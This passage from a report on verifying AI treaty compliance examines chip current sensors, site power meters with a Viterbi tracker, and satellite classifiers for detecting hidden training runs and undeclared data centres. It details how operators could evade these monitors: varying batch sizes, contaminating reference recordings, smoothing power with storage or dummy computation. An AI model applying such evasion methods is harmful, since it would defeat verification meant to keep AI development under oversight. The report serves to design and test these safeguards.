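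That last figure is weaker evidence than the others, since the researchers built the rule to deal with this particular disguise. The rule also raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on ordinary recordings that had not been used to set its threshold. A chip produces 17,280 five-second recordings a day, so even 0.6 points could mean about 100 more false alarms a day from a chip that never trains, unless the verifier waits for several alarms in a row.

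Disguising the training also slowed it down. On the four models for which the researchers report the slowdown, disguised runs processed 28% to 69% fewer tokens per second than ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. At a 69% reduction, a run takes more than three times as long. The disguise that was hardest to detect reduced speed by 34% to 69%. The 28% reduction, on one model, came from a disguise that the classifier caught at least 99% of the time. All the reported slowdowns were therefore larger than the 20% that Scher and Thiergart feared might be enough. But Gargiulo and Kulp do not present these as the best possible disguises, and a state could put far more effort into finding better ones.

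### Learning only what the operator has declared

Kimpson instead uses a one-class model, trained only on recordings of the work the operator has declared. This approach makes sense only if the agreement requires the operator to declare every workload in advance. Otherwise, the range of permitted work is open-ended, and the verifier can't say what counts as a departure from it.

The one-class model is an isolation forest. Each of its 500 trees splits the reference recordings at random, one feature at a time, until individual recordings are isolated. An unusual recording takes fewer splits to isolate than one that resembles many others, so it gets a higher score.

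Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with the same kind of coil. The declared work was prompt-reading, token generation and idling. The one-class model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways that the model had not been trained on.

Longer recordings also made it possible to test the model as a continuous monitor, which is closer to how a verifier would use it. The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five in a row looked wrong. On the test day, 188 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, shared the chip's time with declared inference. The monitor caught all of them. Where an episode set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. (In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began.)

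The monitor raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes of token generation, but Kimpson calculates that, with so short a test, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prompt-reading.

For comparison, Kimpson built a classifier following Gargiulo and Kulp's design and trained it on recordings from the same chip, always leaving out the disguise being tested. This setup is favourable because a real verifier might have to train its classifier on different chips.

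| | Classifier that learns from known violations | One-class model that learns declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings it needs | Training, permitted work and other disguises | Declared work only |
| Detection of disguised training | 100% for most disguises, but 76% in the weakest run | At least 99.9% for every disguise |
| Alarms in 28 minutes of declared token generation | 3 | 0 |
| Response to 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work | No alarm | In alarm 99.8% of the time |
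| Meaning of an alarm | The chip appears to be training | The chip is doing something undeclared |

The two methods detected hidden training about equally well, so the choice between them depends more on what a verifier can obtain and what it wants an alarm to mean. A classifier tests whether a workload is training, which is what a verifier needs to know to enforce a limit on training. The one-class model's alarm is less specific, and a higher score doesn't make training more likely, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored within the same narrow range. The model also flagged a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them all, so no model learned anything. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Using the alarm this way is reasonable if innocent departures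 from the declaration are rare.

A further test suggests that classifiers perform poorly on recordings from a different study. Kimpson used Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings to rebuild two versions of their classifier, then applied both to the new recordings. The version trained without examples of disguise missed one hidden run entirely. The hardened version caught that run but also labelled every window of declared prompt-reading as training. Neither version raised a false alarm on token generation. Both studies used an H200 chip, but differences in the recording equipment may explain part of the result, and Kimpson's rebuilt version did not quite match the original even on the original data. Still, a verifier who installed either version could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

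### When the reference recording is wrong

The one-class model depends entirely on its reference, the recordings of declared work. Kimpson's reference has two parts. The isolation forest learns the patterns of declared work from the first part. The second part, recorded on a different day, sets the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of its windows exceed.

If the verifier forgets to record some of the declared work, the forest flags that work because it isn't in its reference data. When Kimpson built a reference from token generation alone, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the monitor is useless but the verifier will notice immediately.

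The operator might instead secretly train a model while the verifier is recording the reference. If the training gets into the first part of the reference, the forest learns it as normal work. Once training made up 7% of that part, the monitor flagged none of a separate run of full fine-tuning. If the training gets into the second part, it raises the threshold. A share of about 5% is enough, because the threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed. With 90 seconds of training added to 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor completely missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. A higher threshold also produces fewer alarms on permitted work, so the damaged monitor appears to work better than a sound one.

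An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, Kimpson included idle time in the second part of the reference but not the first. The forest therefore gave idling high anomaly scores, which raised the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. False alarms reveal an incomplete reference only if the work is missing from both parts and nothing else has raised the threshold.

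A verifier can look for silent failure with a positive control, by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This would have caught the misplaced idle time, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, compared with 100% for a sound monitor. It would not have caught the 90 seconds of contamination, after which the monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training but missed the hidden run. Open training is too easy to detect, so the control has to resemble declared work about as closely as a real violation would. The verifier therefore needs realistic examples of cheating to test the monitor, even if it can build the monitor without them.

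It would be better to prevent the operator from training while the reference is recorded, and Kimpson recommends that the verifier control the recording for this reason. This could mean giving inspectors temporary access to the code, as Scher and Thiergart envisaged, which would bring back the secrecy problem that the coil was supposed to ease, now at the start of the process. Inspectors identifying nuclear warheads face much the same problem. They can compare a warhead with a template, but first someone has to show that the template is a real warhead.

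One visit would not be enough either. In a rough check, a reference from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the token generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Baker and colleagues consider recording the signatures on the verifier's own hardware, where the operator cannot interfere. But signatures recorded on one chip would then have to match those from another, and Kimpson's results give some reason to doubt that they would. Baker and colleagues also warn that someone could have tampered with the verifier's chips.

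*ShadowScope* (2025), a computer-security system for checking that a graphics chip runs the intended program, may offer a way to cope with natural variation. It divides a trusted recording into short segments and compares each one separately, allowing for some change. However, the program must send small signals marking where each segment begins, so a verifier who suspects the operator would be relying on markers from the operator's own program.

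### From one chip to thousands

Both experiments used a single H200, while frontier training uses thousands of chips. The telemetry study found training on several chips easier to recognise than training on one. The same may be true when measuring electric current, but neither experiment tested it. The models were also small. Kimpson's had only 168 million weights, and its prompt-reading and token generation were the only declared AI work. A commercial data centre serves many models under changing demand, so its reference would have to cover far more. Nobody has measured how much more work that reference would take to record, or whether its variety would make undeclared work easier to hide.

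Kimpson's margin was already thin. The closest hidden run never scored below 0.658, and the alarm threshold was 0.629, but slightly different calibration recordings could plausibly have put it at 0.641. The study also did not include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with, and its simulated operator did not try to adapt to the monitor. The coil sat on the chip's auxiliary power cable, so it missed any current that the chip drew through its slot in the computer.

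Larger models may need longer recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp set up their runs so that at least one full training step fitted into five seconds. Scher and Thiergart calculated that one step of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, took about 6.2 seconds. A five-second recording of such a run could fall entirely between two weight updates. A longer recording would solve that problem, but it would produce more data and delay the alarm.

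A verifier might not need a coil on every chip, since a large run occupies many chips. If a hidden run used a tenth of a site's chips, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. Sampling fails if the operator can tell which chips the verifier is watching and keep the training off them. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a compromise in which both sides know the detection method but the verifier keeps the timing and the sampling secret. Because a coil is easy to see, every server might need an identical sealed housing, whether or not it contains a working sensor. Measuring a cable that feeds many chips instead needs far fewer sensors but mixes the chips' signals.

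## Can a meter at the edge of a data centre find a training run?

A verifier could put one tamper-evident meter on the cable that feeds a building or a row of servers, instead of fitting a sensor to every chip. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues studied whether a meter in that position could reveal training. They tested their detector only on simulated power readings, because they had no measurements from a working data centre. The detector is a line tracker, a statistical procedure that searches for a single pattern, the training cadence, rather than a trained network or forest. It belongs beside the classifiers because it also turns readings into a score and a score into an alarm, and because it works where a treaty meter would probably sit.

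Such a meter might take ten readings a second, a millionth as many as the coil in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. It also measures the total power drawn by everything behind it, so the brief dip in power when one chip updates its weights is lost, and only the repeating pattern shared by thousands of chips is visible.

### A rhythm that grows with the cluster

Measuring the total power of many chips helps the verifier if their power draw rises and falls together. Suppose each of 10,000 chips varies its power by one unit. The total varies by 10,000 units if they vary in step, but only by about 100, the square root of 10,000, if they vary independently, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. Training on one chip is therefore the hardest case for this method. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, since the chip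 had no others to wait for.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded power ten times a second on up to 16 servers, each with four H100 chips. While they fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion weights, power rose and fell with the training steps, and this pattern became stronger as they added servers. The standard deviation of the power grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, as expected when the chips' power use rises and falls together. But the widest swing they describe came during the training of an image generator, when power on 16 servers ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. They link it to a phase in which the program tested the model by having it generate images.

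There is also some evidence from much larger sites. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports readings from a large training job at Microsoft, in which most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). Engineers at the US utility Dominion Energy found the rhythm by accident, according to *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026). They noticed power swings at a data centre's substation after a nearby line failed, and the swings at first looked like an unstable grid. Longer records showed that the load itself was cycling, at about 0.40 hertz according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

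*When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), another Dominion paper, describes a 100-megawatt AI training load whose power oscillated at 0.4 and 0.8 hertz. It shows that an instrument on the grid can still pick up a real training site's oscillations after they pass through power supplies and transformers. This was not a test of detection, because the utility already knew what the site was for.

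### Why a test at one frequency fails

Kimpson and colleagues simulated training runs with a model adapted from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of whether AI sites could destabilise a power grid. Each run completes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second. The chips compute for 55% to 80% of each step, then synchronise, drawing about 30% less power. The length of each step varies randomly by around 10%.

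Kimpson and colleagues made the simulated cadence drift slowly, because each training step lasts until the slowest chip finishes. An overheating chip or a congested network link can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Changes in room temperature shift the speed by another one or two percent over a day. In the simulation, the cadence drifts from its starting value and gradually returns.

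A steady rhythm appears in a frequency spectrum as a narrow peak. A simple test compares the highest peak over several minutes with the background. If the rhythm's frequency drifts during that time, its energy spreads over many frequencies and the peak gets lower. In the simulations, one such test detected 98% of training runs with no drift, 59% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.1 hertz, and 23% at 0.4 hertz. A stricter test, which requires a perfectly regular rhythm, detected at most 3% even without drift, because ordinary variation between steps made the rhythm too irregular.

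### Following the line

The tracker comes from searches for gravitational waves and from passive sonar, where operators follow the hum of a moving ship. It processes five minutes of readings in three stages.

First, the tracker cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates the strength of every frequency in each frame. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. It uses only the part from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, which it divides into 23 narrow bins.

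Second, it converts the spectrogram into a contrast map. For each frame, it divides the power in every bin by the median power of all 23 bins and takes the natural logarithm. A bin at the median gets a contrast of 0, and one at 7.4 times the median gets 2. This step removes slow changes in the site's total power, which affect all the bins alike.

Third, it searches for the path through the map that collects the most contrast without jumping around. The score of the best path is

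V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, 36, and j numbers them in order. The path occupies bin kⱼ in frame j, and L(kⱼ, j) is the contrast of that bin. The first sum is the total contrast along the path. The second is the total number of bins the path moves between neighbouring frames. λ is the penalty for each bin of movement, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. "Max" means the largest value over all possible paths.

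In an invented example, a training line that has a contrast of 2 in each of 36 frames and moves by one bin nine times scores (72 − 9)/36, or 1.75. Inference has no lasting line, but the best path can still pass through bright spots that occur by chance, so inference also gets a positive score. An inference trace shown in the paper scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, after which the tracker is named, finds the best one exactly by working through the frames in order. At each frame, it keeps only the best path ending in each bin, so it never carries more than 23 paths forward.

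Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site where inference used 90% of the peak power available for AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They set the threshold so that 1% of these permitted traces triggered an alarm, then replaced the inference with one large training run. The tracker detected every run when the cadence strayed by up to 0.4 hertz, 99% at 0.8 hertz and 96% at 1.5 hertz. A benchmark test caught every run, but it was given the average spectrum of both kinds of load in advance, which no real verifier would have. There is therefore little room for a better detector unless the operator tries to hide the run. The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it is based on only two alarms among 200 simulated traces.

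### What the meter must be able to do

The requirements for the meter are modest. It must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second.

The first requirement follows from the need for two readings per cycle. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Even two a second should be too few for cadences above 1 hertz, but the simulated meter recorded these as false rhythms at lower frequencies, where the tracker still found them. For example, a rhythm at 1.3 hertz shows up at 0.7. Many real meters filter out such false rhythms and would need about 3.4 readings a second, which is the safer figure to write into a specification.

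Averaging matters because a long average smooths away the very rhythm the verifier wants to find. For a rhythm of frequency f and an averaging time of τ seconds, the share of the rhythm's amplitude that remains is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When a 1 hertz cadence is averaged over one second, the top of the fraction is sin(π), which is zero. Each reading covers exactly one full cycle, so all the readings are the same. With half-second averages, the formula gives sin(π/2) divided by π/2, so about 64% of the amplitude remains. Faster cadences lose more, and at 1.5 hertz only 30% remains. In the simulations, detection was 94% with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages.

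Ordinary accounting meters would be too slow for this, since utilities compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. But the grid already has faster instruments called phasor measurement units, which typically report 30 times a second. Dominion's readings came from these units, and NASPI, a North American group that works on such measurements, describes them as widely deployed for detecting oscillations of roughly 0.1 to 2 hertz. The units belong to utilities in the operator's own country, though, so a foreign verifier would still want its own meter.

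The tracker's frequency range is a bigger concern than the meter. Choukse and colleagues put the interval between power swings at about a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job, and *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) gives a similar range for the length of a step in large runs. The 6.2-second step that Scher and Thiergart calculated for Llama 3.1 corresponds to 0.16 hertz, well below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 hertz. This limit matters because the largest runs, which would be the most important to a treaty, may have the slowest steps. The tracker might still find a run below the limit through its harmonics, the weaker lines that an uneven rhythm produces at multiples of its frequency. Dominion's 0.8-hertz line, at twice 0.4, looks like a harmonic. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could also extend the search to lower frequencies by using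 longer frames, but they tested neither approach.

### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, and reshapes the training to avoid an alarm. They tried eight disguises at a total of 46 settings. The tracker detected at least 95% of the five-minute windows at 43 of the 46 settings.

| Disguise | What the operator does | Most windows hidden from the tracker |
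|---|---|---|
| Random pauses | Adds idle time of varying length between steps | 24% |
| Drift | Adds pauses that slowly lengthen and shorten the steps | 3% |
| Varying work | Processes a different amount of data in each step | 55%, or 73% in a second form |
| Slipping | Shifts the start of each step around a steady average rhythm | 0% |
| Relocation | Moves the cadence towards the edge of the searched range | 0% |
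| Softer edges | Makes the power rise and fall gradually | 0% |
| Filled dips | Runs dummy calculations during synchronisation | 0% |
| Dilution | Shares the meter with other jobs | 0% |

The zeros in the last two rows are somewhat suspect. In the dilution test, the power freed by shrinking the main run went to the small training and fine-tuning jobs, not to inference. These jobs have their own rhythms, which the tracker may have picked up instead. They may also have become easier to detect once filling the main run's dips had flattened its power draw. In a separate test, three other detection rules always caught a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. None of the tests covers a training run on perhaps a tenth of the chips at a site that otherwise runs only inference, which is the case that should worry a verifier most.

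With random pauses, the setting that hid 24% of windows made training take about 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work in each step is a more dangerous disguise because the chips never stand idle. In large runs, the chips often process several small batches of data before they combine their gradients and update the weights. The simulated honest run used eight small batches per step. In the first form of the disguise, the operator picks the number at random for each step, and about one step in ten has 64 or more. The steps then differ so much in length that no regular rhythm is left. The chips process data as fast as before, and a test at one fixed frequency misses 88% of windows.

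The operator pays in another way, because the model learns less from the same data. Each update relies on an average over the step's examples, and beyond some point more examples barely improve that average. A standard formula puts the progress from a step of B small batches at

h(B) = B / (B + S)

where S, the noise scale, measures how much the gradients differ between batches and 1 is the most progress that one step can make. In the researchers' test, S was about 14. A step with 8 batches then achieves 0.36, and one with 64 achieves 0.82. The larger step uses eight times as much computation for a little over twice the progress.

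Kimpson and colleagues measured this extra compute by training a small language model, with 30 million weights, on 400 million tokens. The first form of the disguise needed 267% more compute than undisguised training to reach the same error, well above the 163% that the formula predicted. They also devised a second form, which keeps the average at eight batches but still varies the number widely. It hid more windows, 73%, and needed only 93% more compute. A careful operator would probably need even less, because tuning the training settings for the disguise reduced the figure to 81%.

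It is uncertain whether a frontier run would need a similar amount of extra compute. In the formula, that amount depends on the size of the steps relative to the noise scale. For the first form, the formula predicts 184% more compute with a noise scale of 8 batches, but only 53% more with 128 batches. An operator whose steps are small relative to the noise scale could therefore vary them with less extra compute. But a run that needs 81% more compute also takes 81% longer on the same chips, which gives the verifier more time to watch it.

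### Adding up a day of evidence

A frontier run lasts weeks or months, so a disguise that works in most five-minute windows may still fail. But the verifier can't treat a single alarm as proof, because a day has 288 such windows, and at a 1% false-alarm rate a site with no training run would produce about three alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues instead combine all the windows into one running total of evidence. They first scored 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work for reference. For each new window, they calculate a p-value, which is low when few reference windows score as high:

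p = (1 + number of reference windows with at least the same score) / 5,001

The detector then converts each window's p-value into an e-value, e = 1/(2√p), and multiplies the e-values of successive windows. The alarm goes off when the product exceeds 1,000.

A window that scores above all 5,000 reference windows has a p-value of 1/5,001 and an e-value of about 35.4. One such window is not enough to set off the alarm, but a second one right after it brings the product to about 1,250, which passes the alarm level after ten minutes. A window in the middle of the reference scores has a p-value of about 0.5 and an e-value of 0.71, so it reduces the product by 29%. On permitted work, e-values average 1, but the product tends to shrink over a long series because the many low values outweigh the few high ones. If the windows are independent, the chance that permitted work ever sets off the alarm therefore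 stays below one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

The researchers tested this on 2,000 simulated days of permitted work and got three false alarms. A real site might produce more, because an odd but innocent job could raise the scores of many windows in a row.

Within six hours, the method caught every run that used the first form of varying work. Of the runs that used the second form, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not catch many of the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence didn't grow on average, and this test would probably never flag those runs.

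Those results average over cadences that the simulation picked at random, but an operator who knows the detector would choose a cadence that is hard to detect. The second form evades the tracker best between about 0.9 and 1.3 hertz, where the tracker flagged only 1% to 7% of windows. That range covers two fifths of the cadences tested, so if all the runs that escaped came from it, about a third of the runs there escaped, compared with 13% overall. A variant of the tracker that adds up all possible paths, rather than following only the best one, does slightly better, raising detection of the second form from 28% to 36% of windows.

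### Rhythms that are not training

An alarm from the tracker means that the site's power has a persistent rhythm, not that a model is learning. Kimpson and colleagues explored this difference by simulating five loads that were not training:

- a program that performs every part of a training step but throws away the update
- a program that calculates gradients and never applies them
- a non-AI program that happens to repeat about as often as training
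- a power controller that switches back and forth
- inference with requests that arrive in regular waves

For this test they gave the verifier more than the tracker. They built three decision rules, including a random forest, that perfectly separated ordinary simulated training from ordinary inference. Each rule labelled at least 97% of the traces from all five loads as training. A better classifier would not solve the problem, because no classifier can use power readings alone to tell apart two loads that draw identical power.

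The first program matters little in practice, because an operator with something to hide has no reason to imitate training. Some of the others could get an honest operator into trouble. Inference for a chatbot is irregular, and the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also states that inference doesn't create the electrical patterns of training. But a company might run a large batch of prepared questions through a model, for instance to evaluate it, and the chips might then work in step. Vercellino and colleagues measured batch inference on only one server, so their results can't show whether many servers would synchronise.

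Chips can also produce a rhythm on their own. The power-management system of an A100 created one between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. Across a large site, such rhythms should mostly cancel, because the controllers of separate chips are not synchronised. Kimpson and colleagues suggest listing each site's known rhythms and ignoring any that remain, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own instruments. They admit that an operator who knew the list could move a training run into one of the ignored ranges. Dominion's training load, at 0.4 hertz, would have been ignored if the A100's range were on the list.

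Permitted training causes a similar problem. Most proposed agreements would allow training below some threshold, and the rhythm the tracker detects does not show how many operations a run has performed. The tracker would therefore be most useful at sites where the operator has declared only inference. Elsewhere, an alarm might only confirm training that the operator had already reported.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how realistic the simulated inference is. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own simulation, which they have not compared with measurements. They deliberately made it noisy, which should make the test harder. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models the power use of whole inference sites from measured traces and could be used to check the simulation.

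There is no public recording of training at a large site. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides open recordings, but only of individual chips. Vercellino and colleagues published data from up to 16 servers, but their estimates for whole facilities are simulations in one-minute steps, which are far too coarse to show the cadence. Dominion has more than a year of suitable readings from a real training site. Running the tracker on them would be an obvious next test, and a similar record from a large inference site would show how often it raises false alarms.

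### When the operator smooths the load

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate the most serious way to hide the rhythm, which is to place a battery or another energy store between the chips and the meter. An operator could charge it during synchronisation and discharge it while the chips compute. The meter would then record a flat load, and the training would still run at full speed.

The energy store could be small. Suppose a run draws 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and 70 megawatts for the next 0.3 seconds. The average is 91 megawatts, so the store has to absorb 21 megawatts for 0.3 seconds, which is less than 2 kilowatt-hours. The power is the difficulty, because the equipment must handle 21 megawatts and switch between charging and discharging every second for months, which wears it out and wastes some energy in each cycle.

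Operators have good reasons to smooth their load even if they have nothing to hide, because large swings can damage generators and disturb other customers. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the organisation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid issued an alert in May 2026 listing AI training among the loads most likely to cause oscillations. A flat power curve is therefore poor evidence of cheating. As smoothing spreads, a verifier may lose the signal at the edge of the site even if no one is trying to evade detection.

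Choukse and colleagues, who include engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compare three ways of smoothing power use. First, software can run dummy calculations when a chip would otherwise be idle. The team's version slowed training by less than 5%, and Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program in the company's own data centres. Second, Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold their power above a set floor. In a simulation based on a real training job, a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. The third method, energy storage, wastes the least energy.

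Kimpson and colleagues reply that the verifier can move the meter, or add a second one, between the store and the chips, where the rhythm is intact. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge at the training cadence. Both options work if the store serves a whole building or a row of racks. But Choukse and colleagues conclude that storage is best placed inside each rack. With storage there, the verifier would need a meter in every rack and would lose much of the advantage of measuring at the edge of the site.

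Moving the meter does not help against dummy calculations or a power floor, since these flatten the load inside the chip, before the current reaches any cable. They may not flatten it completely, because on the GB200 short peaks and the limit on the floor can leave a swing of at least 20% of the chip's rated power. The tracker might still find a rhythm in that swing, but nobody has tested it on a load smoothed in this way.

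## Can image classifiers find data centres that nobody has declared?

If an operator has hidden a whole site, the verifier must find the building before it can put a meter on any of its cables. Satellite images are the obvious place to start because they require no consent. An image classifier would recognise data centres but not whether they were being used for training, so at best it would produce a list of places to investigate.

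There appears to be no published classifier for AI data centres with known error rates. Analysts do find such sites in images, but mostly by eye, and they usually start from a news story, a permit or a company announcement.

### What a large site looks like from above

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that maps AI data centres, distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of three features. Rows of cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a regular line along the side. A substation, which converts high-voltage power from the grid, stands nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the main hall is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. A building with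 only trucks and loading bays along its edges is more likely a warehouse.

These details are visible only in sharp images, with pixels of about 50 centimetres or less. They also vary between countries. American substations are usually open grey lots full of metal frames, but those in China and the United Arab Emirates may be inside buildings. A classifier trained on American sites could therefore rely on a feature that is missing where the verifier most wants to look.

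Data centres are easier to spot during construction than once they are running, when they change very little from the outside. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-metre pixels, are detailed enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, which gives a verifier many chances to notice one. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

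Thermal images could help to distinguish a working data centre from an empty shell. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a thermal image with 3.5-metre resolution that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. But such images may not show whether a site is used for AI, because the Rockdale site mines bitcoin and an AI site's chillers and transformers would give off heat in much the same way.

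### How a classifier would search a country

According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day in high resolution, while one analyst can review about 100 a day. At that rate, an analyst would need roughly 79,000 working days to review the contiguous United States once. A classifier would instead divide the country into tiles, score each one and send the highest-scoring tiles to people for review.

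The closest thing to a published data-centre detector is a master's thesis from before the AI building boom, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016). Buskirk trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on data from 79 Landsat 8 satellite scenes. The abstract gives no error rates. Most of Landsat 8's images have 30-metre pixels, so a 300-metre hall would be ten pixels long and its generators would be too small to see.

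A search for oil refineries gives a better idea of what to expect. *OGNet* (Sheng, Irvin and colleagues, 2020) used a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a round storage tank. The network learns its filters from labelled examples, so nobody has to specify what a refinery looks like.

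The data set had 7,066 aerial images, of which 149 showed US refineries. The others were random landscapes and images chosen because they resembled refineries or their surroundings. In a test on nine refineries and 697 other places, the classifier found all nine and raised three false alarms.

Sheng and colleagues then ran their classifier on the contiguous United States, in 5.08 million tiles, each 1.25 kilometres across. After they removed two regions with many false alarms, 1,902 detections remained. People checked these by hand and confirmed 114 refineries, along with 336 petroleum terminals, which the classifier had not been trained to find. The other 1,452 were false alarms, typically grain elevators, water-treatment works and chemical plants. Refineries made up 75% of detections in the test but only 6% in the nationwide search, mainly because they are much rarer in the country than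 in the test set.

The classifier found 108 of the 147 refineries in public databases. Nearly half of the misses were due to wrong coordinates in the databases, so the true detection rate was probably about 85%. The test was easy, though, since many of those refineries must have been among the training examples. The classifier found only six refineries that weren't in the databases, including an abandoned one. It did worse on terminals, detecting 24% of those in the databases, but it found 142 that weren't in them.

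The classifier reduced five million tiles to about 1,900 places, few enough for a small team of verifiers to check. A data-centre version could start from a similar number of examples, because Epoch AI listed 96 AI sites in late November 2026. But data centres are harder to recognise than refineries, which have distinctive round tanks and which nobody was trying to hide.

Image classifiers are better at recognising facilities that look distinctive. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (Pritt and Chern, 2020) describes a classifier trained on 63 categories. It recognised 99% of wind farms and an even higher share of nuclear power plants, but only 24% of office buildings, which it confused with fire stations, car dealerships and barns. A data centre surrounded by chillers is probably easier to recognise than an office building but harder than a wind farm, and concealing more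 of its cooling equipment would make it harder to recognise.

The availability and cost of images are another constraint. OGNet used free aerial photographs, which cover only the United States, and reduced them to 2.5-metre pixels. At 50 centimetres per pixel, the same area has 25 times as many pixels. Commercial images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so one pass over an area the size of the contiguous United States would cost about $120 million. A national government could afford that, but it would be cheaper to look for large new buildings in the free Sentinel-2 images and buy sharp images only of those.

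Classifiers can already search the whole planet for distinctive objects. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped the world's commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines from high-resolution images, using a second model to filter out false alarms. Newer tools make such searches easier. AlphaEarth Foundations, from Google DeepMind (2025), condenses a year of satellite data into a short list of numbers for every ten-metre square. Since September 2026, Earth Index, the search tool described in Earth Genome's *Visualizing a Planet of Embeddings*, has let users map things by describing them in plain language. Nobody appears to have published a test of either tool on data centres.

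### What analysts achieve now

Epoch AI's public hub is the most complete map of large AI sites. The 96 sites it listed in late November had a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment, excluding cooling. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the estimate was 15%, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported.

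The 46% figure gives little indication of how often Epoch AI's analysts would find a site that a government was keeping secret. They mostly look for the largest sites, and mostly in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. Much of the remaining capacity may be in smaller or older data centres that Epoch AI has not tried to list.

Most discoveries begin with text. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and saw that the buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes the images come first, as when the analysts were looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. AI tools help them search permits and other documents, but people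 search the images and identify the sites. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took a similar approach, starting from vendors' records and checking the buildings by eye.

Software plays a larger part in estimating a site's size. Epoch AI's statistical model predicts cooling capacity from the type of equipment and details such as the number and diameter of the fans. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, it estimated 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But a person has to identify the equipment correctly first. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

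Once a data centre's location is known, images can be used to check its builder's claims about progress. The Federation of American Scientists' study, by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's hub, compares the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

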